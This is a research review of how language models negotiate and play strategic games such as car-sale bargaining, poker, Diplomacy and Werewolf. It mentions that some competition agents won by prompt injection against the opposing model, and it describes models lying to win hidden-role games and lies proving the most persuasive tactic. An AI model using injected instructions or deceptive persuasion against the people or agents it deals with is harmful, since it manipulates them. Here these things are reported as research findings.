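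Suppose a seller cares most about a high price, a late delivery and a low allowance for the old car. Its last offer was $40,000 with delivery in 20 days, and it believes the buyer wants a lower price. The seller's permitted prices span $30,000 and its delivery times span 53 days, so a $3,000 discount is 0.10 of the price range and a 16-day delay is 0.30 of the delivery range.

| New offer | Concession toward buyer | Seller's own gain |
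|---|---|---|
| $37,000, delivery in 20 days | 0.10 | (−0.10 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ −0.03 |
| $37,000, delivery in 36 days | 0.10 | (−0.10 + 0.30 + 0) / 3 ≈ +0.07 |

The buyer gets the same discount in both rows, but the seller gets something in return only in the second. If the agents bargained well, their own gain should usually be positive on turns when they made a concession. Qwen3-235B's gain on those turns was typically near zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least for its concessions.

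The measure is a little unfair to patient negotiators, since an agent that concedes something on one turn to get something back on the next will score badly on the first. But the final deals suggest that the sellers never got anything back. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got nearly the same price as sellers who didn't, within $1,000 on average.

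Across 123 sedan deals, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price.

The researchers also had the agents plan each offer by naming something to give up, something to ask for in return and a package combining the two. When both sides were informed, planning didn't make deals more efficient, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, which could be chance. In one example, the agents made sensible proposals but didn't build on each other's. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 allowance for the old car, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

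Knowing the other side's priorities did make deals more efficient. A contract is fully efficient if no change could help one side without hurting the other. Deals among uninformed agents were an average distance of 0.084 from the nearest such contract, compared with 0.053 among informed agents. So the models used the information to find deals that suited both sides better, but failed to use it for their own advantage. In this report's terms, they showed some cooperative competence but weak strategic competence.

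### What a model represents and what it plays

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what it has worked out internally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used a tool called a probe to look inside three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in successive layers. To build a probe, researchers collect these numbers from many games in which they know the hidden fact, such as an opponent's card. They then fit a simple formula, essentially a weighted sum, that predicts the fact from the numbers, and test it on new games. Good predictions show that the information is present in the model in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

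The researchers used three kinds of game. In the matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B, and a table gives the payoffs. The poker game is Kuhn poker, a simple betting game, enlarged to three players and 20 cards. In The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word. Each player says a related word, and the one who doesn't know the secret has to blend in and guess it.

Sobotka and colleagues describe two gaps, one of which is between what the model observes and what it believes. In four of five tests, the probes' estimates were more accurate than the answers the model gave when asked. But even these estimates got worse when the model had to combine several inferences, and they responded less and less correctly to new evidence as a game went on.

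The other gap is between what a model believes its opponent will do and how the model acts. Suppose a model that plays A earns 6 points if its opponent also plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B. If the model plays B, it earns 3 points against A and 8 against B. When the opponent plays A 80% of the time, A averages 5.2 points and B averages 4.0, so the model should always play A. A model that plays A only 60% of the time averages about 4.7.

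In about 95% of the matrix games, the model would have earned more by always choosing the best reply to the opponent strategy that the probe decoded. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play. The same pattern held when the researchers used the models' stated beliefs instead of the probe's output.

The 95% figure overstates how strategic the problem is. It counts any improvement, however small. In about half of games with random payoffs like these, one action is better whatever the opponent does, so a model needs no belief about the opponent to choose it. A model that still plays the worse action has failed to compare payoffs. Some of the failure came from a simpler bias, as Llama strongly favoured whichever action was labelled A. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not work anything out in writing.

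Newer models did much better. For GPT-5.4 mini, acting on its own stated beliefs would have improved the expected payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, stated more accurate beliefs and showed little preference for a letter. The gap is therefore a weakness of some models under some conditions, and doesn't support claims about language models in general.

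The opponents in these matrix games followed a fixed strategy, so there was nothing to gain from building a relationship. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) studied games in which the same two players meet repeatedly. The models did well when the game rewarded looking after their own interests, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and badly when the players had to coordinate. That is almost the reverse of the car sale, where agents found better joint deals and neglected their own interests. The results may differ because the models in the repeated games were older, or because the car buyers and sellers could talk.

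### Whether toughness pays

If accommodating agents do badly, tougher ones might do better. The largest test is a competition in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Entrants came from over 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan, and the tasks ranged from simple sales to contracts with many terms.

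Warm agents tended to get better results. Aggressive agents sometimes got very good terms when they reached a deal, but they more often reached none, as Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports. To see how that can favour warmth, suppose a tough agent keeps 70% of the gain from a deal but closes only 60% of its deals, while a warm one keeps half and closes 95%. The tough agent averages 42% of the possible gain and the warm one 47.5%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

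Warmth may not have caused the better results in the competition, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. A warm agent can still hold firm on price. Some agents did well using methods with no human equivalent, such as prompt injection, in which a message contains hidden or misleading instructions for the model that reads it.

Holding firm was profitable in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), where a buyer and a seller haggled over a price without knowing each other's limit. The surplus is the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded relatively little. It made a deal 91.7% of the time and kept 72.6% of the surplus in those deals. Its average was about 67% with failed negotiations counted as zero, so a softer seller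 that closed every deal would have to keep two-thirds of the surplus to match it. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the most as a buyer and kept only 24.3%.

More capable models don't always bargain harder. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared models as buyers in a simulated supply chain. GPT-5.2 left the seller $2,823 of the surplus, and GPT-4o-mini left $1,699. The older, weaker model reached deals less reliably but kept more when it succeeded. But when Anthropic had Claude agents trade its employees' belongings for them, its stronger Opus model earned $3.64 more than its weaker Haiku model for selling the same item, according to Practical Ecommerce. That is a sizeable advantage, because Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

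The car-sale experiment had no human negotiators, so it can't show whether the models bargained worse than people. Two other studies suggest that models can bargain about as well as people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) had 216 people and several language models play the same trading games. The two groups earned similar amounts overall, although the models traded more cautiously. Statistical agents designed for the task earned the most, with aggressive offers that the other side often rejected. *PieArena* (2026) compares AI agents with 167 human sessions at an elite business school, and concludes that the best agents negotiate at the level of MBA students.

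Evidence on the newest models is thinner. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) described Claude agents that traded books for employees after a short chat with each of them. The agents traded well, but the results fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about their users' tastes. This is nearly the opposite of the car-sale result, but the goal was for everyone to get a book they liked, so hard bargaining mattered less. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) mentions a comparison of five leading models but doesn't name them or the winner.

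### Are the models too agreeable?

The sellers may have been generous because of how companies train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. This tends to make the model helpful and agreeable, but could also make it a worse negotiator. Interlake Mecalux's *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior*, a company's summary of an academic study, quotes the study's researchers as saying that AI agents act as if any agreement were better than none. It suggests that training on human ratings may be the cause, but gives no test of the idea.

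The car-sale experiment is weak evidence for this explanation because its instructions also encouraged agreement. The researchers told both sides that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider any reasonable offer. This was sound advice because walking away was worth the same as the worst permitted contract, so almost any deal was better than none. An agent that accepted a poor final offer may have been following its instructions and making the right choice. But the encouragement to agree doesn't by itself explain why sellers gave so much away early in the negotiation, since the researchers also told them to get something in return for each concession.

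General agreeableness also doesn't explain why the two roles differed. Qwen sellers moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted, but buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted, even though both were the same model. The model may have learned from ordinary text that salespeople try to please and customers hold out. DeepSeek-R1 was accommodating in both roles.

In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models captured more of the surplus as sellers than as buyers, while closing slightly fewer deals. The sellers' weakness in the car experiment is therefore probably due to its particular set-up at least as much as to any general habit of language models.

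Agreeableness explains the matrix games even less well. A model choosing between A and B has nobody to please, yet the three open models still failed to act on what they had inferred. Sobotka and colleagues also tested versions of the Qwen3 models without assistant training and found much the same gap between internal and stated beliefs, but they did not test those versions for the gap between beliefs and actions. Running the car negotiations with a model before and after its assistant training would show how much of the accommodation comes from the training.

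### Is this the opposite of Cicero?

The car-sale agents understood their partners but bargained weakly, whereas Cicero played well but persuaded poorly. These results aren't a double dissociation, because the agents didn't take the same tests. Nobody measured how well Cicero sells cars, or how well Qwen3-235B plays Diplomacy or persuades people. The standards also differed, since Cicero persuaded less well than humans in the same games, while the car sellers fell short of what a shrewd negotiator could in theory have achieved.

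Combining the persuasion trials with the bargaining experiments as if they described one agent is also misleading, because they mostly tested different models. One model in both kinds of study was Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the canvassers at raising donations. In *TERMS-Bench*, it held out for more than four rounds on average when it opened as the seller, and scored at least 0.75 on the benchmark's measure of surplus captured. Doubao 2.0 Pro settled in about two rounds and scored 0.55. On this evidence, Opus 4.6 is good at both persuading and bargaining.

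*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, but between two sides of communication. It tested five language models in a game about credibility. A sender describes something it knows about, such as a used car, and may exaggerate or leave things out. A receiver can check only a few of the claims before judging what is true. Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, and vice versa. Because every model played both roles, this could be a double dissociation between speaking and listening. With only five models, however, some of these reversals could arise by chance, and the senders had to convince other models instead of people.

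The design of the agents may account for much of the contrast with Cicero. Cicero has a planner that turns its forecasts of the other players into orders. The language models in the car sale and the matrix games had to take that step themselves, and they failed at it. Sobotka and colleagues in effect did a small part of the planner's job when they calculated the best reply to a decoded belief, and payoffs improved for the three open models. A similar calculation would be harder in the car sale, because a good offer depends on how the other side will respond over many turns. Cosentino and colleagues suggest giving negotiators an explicit search over sequences of offers, or training them on whole negotiations.

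## Rankings of language models across games, and agents trained to speak

Researchers never gave Cicero and the car-sale agents the same tests, but they now publish rankings of dozens of language models that play the same games. If skill with moves and skill with words are separate, a model that leads at chess or poker may not lead at Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and daily votes. The villagers win by eliminating every wolf, and the wolves win once there are as many wolves as villagers.

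### Do the same models lead every game?

Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle run Game Arena, a public platform where AI models play games against one another. In February 2026 the platform added Werewolf and poker to its chess ranking. Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. The Decoder reported in *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* that they led all the rankings, but the final poker results were not due until two days after Kelly's announcement. The shared top two is consistent with a single ability behind both games, though two models from one company are very weak evidence.

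By November there was much more data. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 147,015 matches across ten games. The ten don't include Werewolf, but two of them depend on language. In Bargaining, two players exchange offers and messages to divide books, hats and basketballs, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. In Word Association, which resembles the party game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue and a partner guesses which words on the board it refers to.

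Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall and led at chess, Bargaining and Word Association. It had not played poker, where GPT-6 Astra led. A rank correlation calculated from the published ratings measures how closely the order of the models in another game matches their order at chess. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Game | Uses language | Models | Rank correlation with chess |
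|---|---|---|---|
| Word Association | Yes | 37 | 0.79 |
| Checkers | No | 39 | 0.66 |
| Bargaining | Yes | 39 | 0.62 |
| Dots and Boxes | No | 39 | 0.43 |
| Poker | No | 28 | 0.34 |

Models' rankings at chess are closer to their rankings in a word game than to their rankings at checkers, and furthest from their rankings at poker. If language made the difference, the chess rankings should be closer to the checkers rankings than to those for either language game. The rankings for the two language games correlate at 0.70, which is lower than the correlation between Word Association and chess.

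There are too few models for a gap of 0.1 between two of these correlations to mean anything. Many of the models are also closely related and come from the same company, so the table has fewer independent cases than it appears to. One odd result can also shift a correlation. Gemini 4 Carbon came last at Dots and Boxes, and excluding it raises that correlation to 0.55. It wrote more than twice as much per turn in that game as any other model, so it may have run into some limit rather than misunderstood the game.

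### General ability, and what it can hide

The obvious explanation for the high correlations is that some models are better at nearly everything because they are newer, larger or better trained. Two skills can therefore be separate and still correlate strongly across models.

Suppose a model's chess score is its general ability plus a talent for chess, and its word-game score is the same general ability plus an unrelated talent for words. If general ability has four times the variance of either talent, the correlation between the two scores is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, about the figure for chess and Word Association. But among models with equal general ability, the scores would be unrelated. A ranking from GPT-5 mini to Gemini 4 Carbon covers a very wide range of general ability, so it will mostly measure that.

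Comparing individual pairs of models is more informative. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and the weakest model in each game is rated 0.

| Game | Claude Opus 4.6 | Grok 4.20 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50 | 663 |
| Bargaining | 172 | 220 |
| Word Association | 276 | 34 |
| Poker | 352 | 264 |

Grok is far better than Opus at chess, and Opus is far better at Word Association. Both gaps are much too large to be chance. A single ability that helped at both games would have put the same model ahead in both, so general ability isn't the whole explanation. But Grok also does better at Bargaining, which uses language, and Opus does better at poker, which doesn't, so the difference isn't simply that Opus is better at games that use language and Grok at games that don't.

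Part of such a difference may be effort. Plomecka and colleagues compare Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly equal overall ratings in an earlier release. Opus 5 won their matches at every board game except chess, and Sol won at poker and Bargaining, which looks like a split between planning and social reasoning. However, Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn in the board games it won, and Sol wrote more than twice as much in poker and Bargaining. Each model did better where it thought longer. (Sol's lead at Bargaining was also only 12 wins to 8.)

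Word Association has another weakness as a test of communication, because both partners are copies of the same model. A model could score well by giving hints that only a copy of itself would understand, like the Hanabi agents that did well with copies of themselves but badly with people.

### Games with hidden roles

The closest recent substitute for a Werewolf ranking comes from *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), in which models played 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. Copies of one model played as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra came first, 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that it would win 92% of their games. Astra also came first at poker and third at chess in Game Arena, so the leaders overlap here as well.

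One of Patel's games shows why you can't tell from a win which skill produced it. Astra was playing the evil team, whose leader, the Demon, has to avoid execution. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good player who learns who might be evil. A teammate whose power worked even after death privately offered to let the Demon accuse it. The good team executed the teammate, and a good player whose role allowed it to check confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won. The sacrifice was a strategic idea, but it worked only because the accusation was convincing, and the win rate doesn't separate the strategy from the persuasion.

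An earlier Werewolf benchmark by Foaster rates models separately as wolves and as villagers. Each of the seven models played ten matches against every other model, and GPT-5 led clearly. Foaster treats the wolf rating as a measure of manipulation and the villager rating as a measure of resistance to it. These ratings come close to separating speaking from listening, but wolves also choose whom to kill, and villagers also have to persuade one another.

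In one of these games Kimi-K2, playing a wolf, mentioned which player the wolves had attacked during the night. Only the wolves and the Witch, a villager with one healing potion and one poison, could have known. After this careless play, Kimi-K2 bluffed rather well by claiming to be the Witch. Many players believed it for a while, although the real Witch eventually used the poison to undo the lie. Foaster can also record whom each player means to vote for before and after every message, much as Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded orders before and after each conversation. Changes in those intended votes would measure persuasion much better than the final ranking does.

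Some rankings don't measure either skill well. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams. One of its four games was Secret Mafia, another relative of Werewolf. A small group of agents made so many invalid moves in it that others could rise in the ranking just by staying in the game until an opponent failed. The organisers found much cleaner results in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

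### Language models at Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play full-press Diplomacy with no special training. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. A model's score was the number of years it survived plus its final supply centres, with a bonus for winning early.

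The scores correlated at 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. If the calculation used all 13 models in the benchmark, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.88. General ability would explain such a correlation, but skill at communication might too, since people presumably vote for answers that are clear and agreeable as well as correct.

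The two best models were OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, and Duffy and colleagues ran both again without messages.

| Version | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Without talk | 3.1 points | 0.021 |
| With talk | 0.65 points | 0.79 |

They suggest that o3's good relations with other players held it back. After each round of negotiation, every player labelled the others on a scale from enemy to ally. Players usually became more hostile to a country as its army grew, but they stayed friendly to o3 even when its army was large. o3 may have avoided taking territory from players it had befriended, an obligation it did not have in games without negotiation.

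If this is right, the score penalizes cooperating well, because a player that keeps its word to a weak neighbour gives up centres and so looks like a worse strategist than one that doesn't. But the evidence is thin. Although one lead is statistically significant and the other isn't, that doesn't show that the leads differ. Judging from the p-values, o3's lead shrank by about 2.5 points with a standard error of about 2.8, so the whole change could be chance. Talk may also have helped Kimi-K2, or helped o3's neighbours combine against it. The saved games should allow a more direct test of whether o3 passed up centres it could have taken from players who called it an ally, while taking centres from others.

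A model's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompts to demand attacks, Devstral-Small went from winning three games out of ten as France to winning nine. They ranked the models using plainer prompts, so the ranking partly reflects how aggressively each model plays without being told to attack.

They also tested persuasion separately from winning. They set up a position in which all the other countries considered Turkey an enemy, told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using a given method, and ran one round of negotiation. They ran 20 trials of each method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to empathy or fairness, which achieved very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1-mini persuaded almost no one.

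Unlike a full game, this design holds the position on the board constant. But Mistral-Small, another small open model, played all six listeners, so the results may reflect that model's weaknesses more than the persuaders' strengths. Persuaders also succeeded if a listener merely stopped calling Turkey an enemy, whereas in the 2024 games with Cicero, a suggestion counted as persuasive only if it changed an order.

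### Training a Werewolf player to speak

Another way to separate the skills is to train an agent's speech and see how much better it plays. Werewolf is a good game for this because it is mostly talk. But methods for finding good strategies need a limited list of options, and a player can say anything.

In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) get around this by sorting statements into types. Their method, latent-space policy optimisation, runs in a cycle.

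1. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, plays all seven seats. Whenever a player has to speak, the model drafts several different statements and uses one at random.
2. Another program converts every statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar statements together. One group might contain wolves' false claims to be the Seer, who can check other players' roles.
3. The researchers define a simplified game in which a player picks a group instead of words. An algorithm from poker, counterfactual regret minimisation, then plays this game against itself many times.
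4. They retrain the language model to prefer statements from the groups that did well.
5. The retrained model drafts new statements, and the cycle starts again.

In the third step, the algorithm keeps a running total for each option *a*, called its regret:

new total = old total + (result with *a* − result with the current strategy).

Suppose a wolf's current strategy wins 50% of the time in some situation, but claiming to be the Seer would have won 60%. The total for that claim rises by 0.1, and the algorithm makes the claim more often in future. (Xu and colleagues write that the retraining prefers statements with lower regret. By their own formula, higher regret marks the better option, so this is probably a slip.)

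In the first cycle, wolves sometimes revealed that they were wolves. By the third, they had stopped doing this and were inventing Seer results and steering suspicion away from each other. Against the final version of the agent, the win rate rose from 54% to 73% as wolves and from 18% to 27% as villagers.

Some of that improvement is in strategy rather than wording, because steps 2 and 3 train the agent to decide when to claim to be the Seer. To test the wording more directly, Xu and colleagues took the agent after one cycle and compared it with a version that chose among the same types of statement but wrote them with the original language model, using a few earlier statements as examples. The retrained agent won 70% of games as wolves and 30% as villagers, compared with 63% and 25% for the other version. The stated error margins are 8 to 12 percentage points, so the benefit of better wording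 could be zero.

They also built a Cicero-like agent, which picked one of 13 fixed types of statement and then put it into words. Against the same final agent, it won 66% of games as wolves and 21% as villagers. The final agent won 73% and 27% in those roles when it played against itself. These differences are also within the margins of error.

### Choosing words for the next speaker

In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) train a model to word a player's statements and leave votes and night actions to an existing agent. The title refers to an economic model in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will respond. Here the leader is the current speaker and the follower is the next one.

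During training, a large language model drafts the speaker's message. It also writes three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not. A smaller model, the refiner, rewrites the draft in eight ways. A third model then estimates how likely the next player would be to give each of the six replies after each version. The score of a version *u* is

*R*(*u*) = sum of ln *P*(wanted reply | *u*) − sum of ln *P*(unwanted reply | *u*).

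Suppose one version makes a wanted reply, such as "I'll vote for Bob too", twice as likely as another version does, and an unwanted reply half as likely. Its score is higher by ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.4. Training makes the refiner more likely to write versions that score above the average of the eight, and less likely to write the rest. In an actual game, the refiner writes only one version, which the player then says.

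Zhang and colleagues added refiners to two existing agents in each of three games, using a separate refiner for each game. They then ran 500 matches per game in which different agents played together. The simpler agent, ReAct, just reasons in writing before it acts. In Werewolf, the stronger agent used latent-space policy optimisation.

| Game | ReAct | ReAct with refiner | Stronger agent | Stronger agent with refiner |
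|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 35.0% | 39.7% | 38.6% | 44.7% |
| Avalon | 48.7% | 56.4% | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | 43.1% | 45.1% | 48.5% | 51.5% |

All six win rates rose. Each gain in Werewolf is at most about two standard errors, so none is decisive alone, but together they make a real effect likely.

The effect in Werewolf was much larger when every player on a team had the refiner. Against ordinary ReAct agents, villagers won 52% of 50 matches with the refiner, compared with 18% without it. The wolves' win rate rose less, from 80% to 88%, which could be chance. Villagers may have benefited more because they can win only if enough of them agree on whom to vote out. In Avalon, the evil team's win rate rose from 16% to 50%, while the good team's stayed at 72%.

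Training only to prevent unwanted replies didn't change the win rates in Werewolf, which stayed at 18% and 80%. Players can accuse someone in many ways, so making three particular accusations less likely probably doesn't prevent the others.

Scrambling Cicero's messages made no clear difference to its results, but here changing only the messages helped agents win. This is good evidence that speech can be improved separately from strategy and that it can affect results. But the refiner sees the player's hidden role and the state of the game, so it can change what a message claims as well as how it sounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its messages also grew longer during training. In the persuasion trials, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write briefly and slowly, so a refiner with a word limit would be worth testing.

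The refiner was trained entirely on a language model's predictions of what another model would say. To test whether it worked on people, Zhang and colleagues had 16 volunteers play five games of Werewolf each, as the only human among seven players. ReAct won 20.7% of the time without the refiner and 28.8% with it, while the stronger agent's win rate rose from 41.3% to 44.1%. The humans, two of whom had never heard the rules before, won 40%. Each kind of agent filled only about 80 seats in these games, so even the larger gain could easily be due to chance.

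The paper also reports that people voted against the refined agents less often. But its published averages imply that the one human cast between five and six votes per game, when a seven-player game normally ends after two or three. Even if the pattern is right, fewer votes show that an agent avoided suspicion, not that it changed anyone's mind.

In the study that gave people Cicero's advice, messages seemed to help mainly players who also had good moves. Zhang and colleagues write that the refiner also helped stronger agents more. In mixed groups, that was true in Werewolf (6.1 points for the stronger agent against 4.7 for the weaker) and One Night Ultimate Werewolf (3.0 against 2.0), but in Avalon the weaker agent gained about twice as much (7.7 against 3.9). On these figures, better speech helped weak and strong players about equally, at least when the listeners were other language models.
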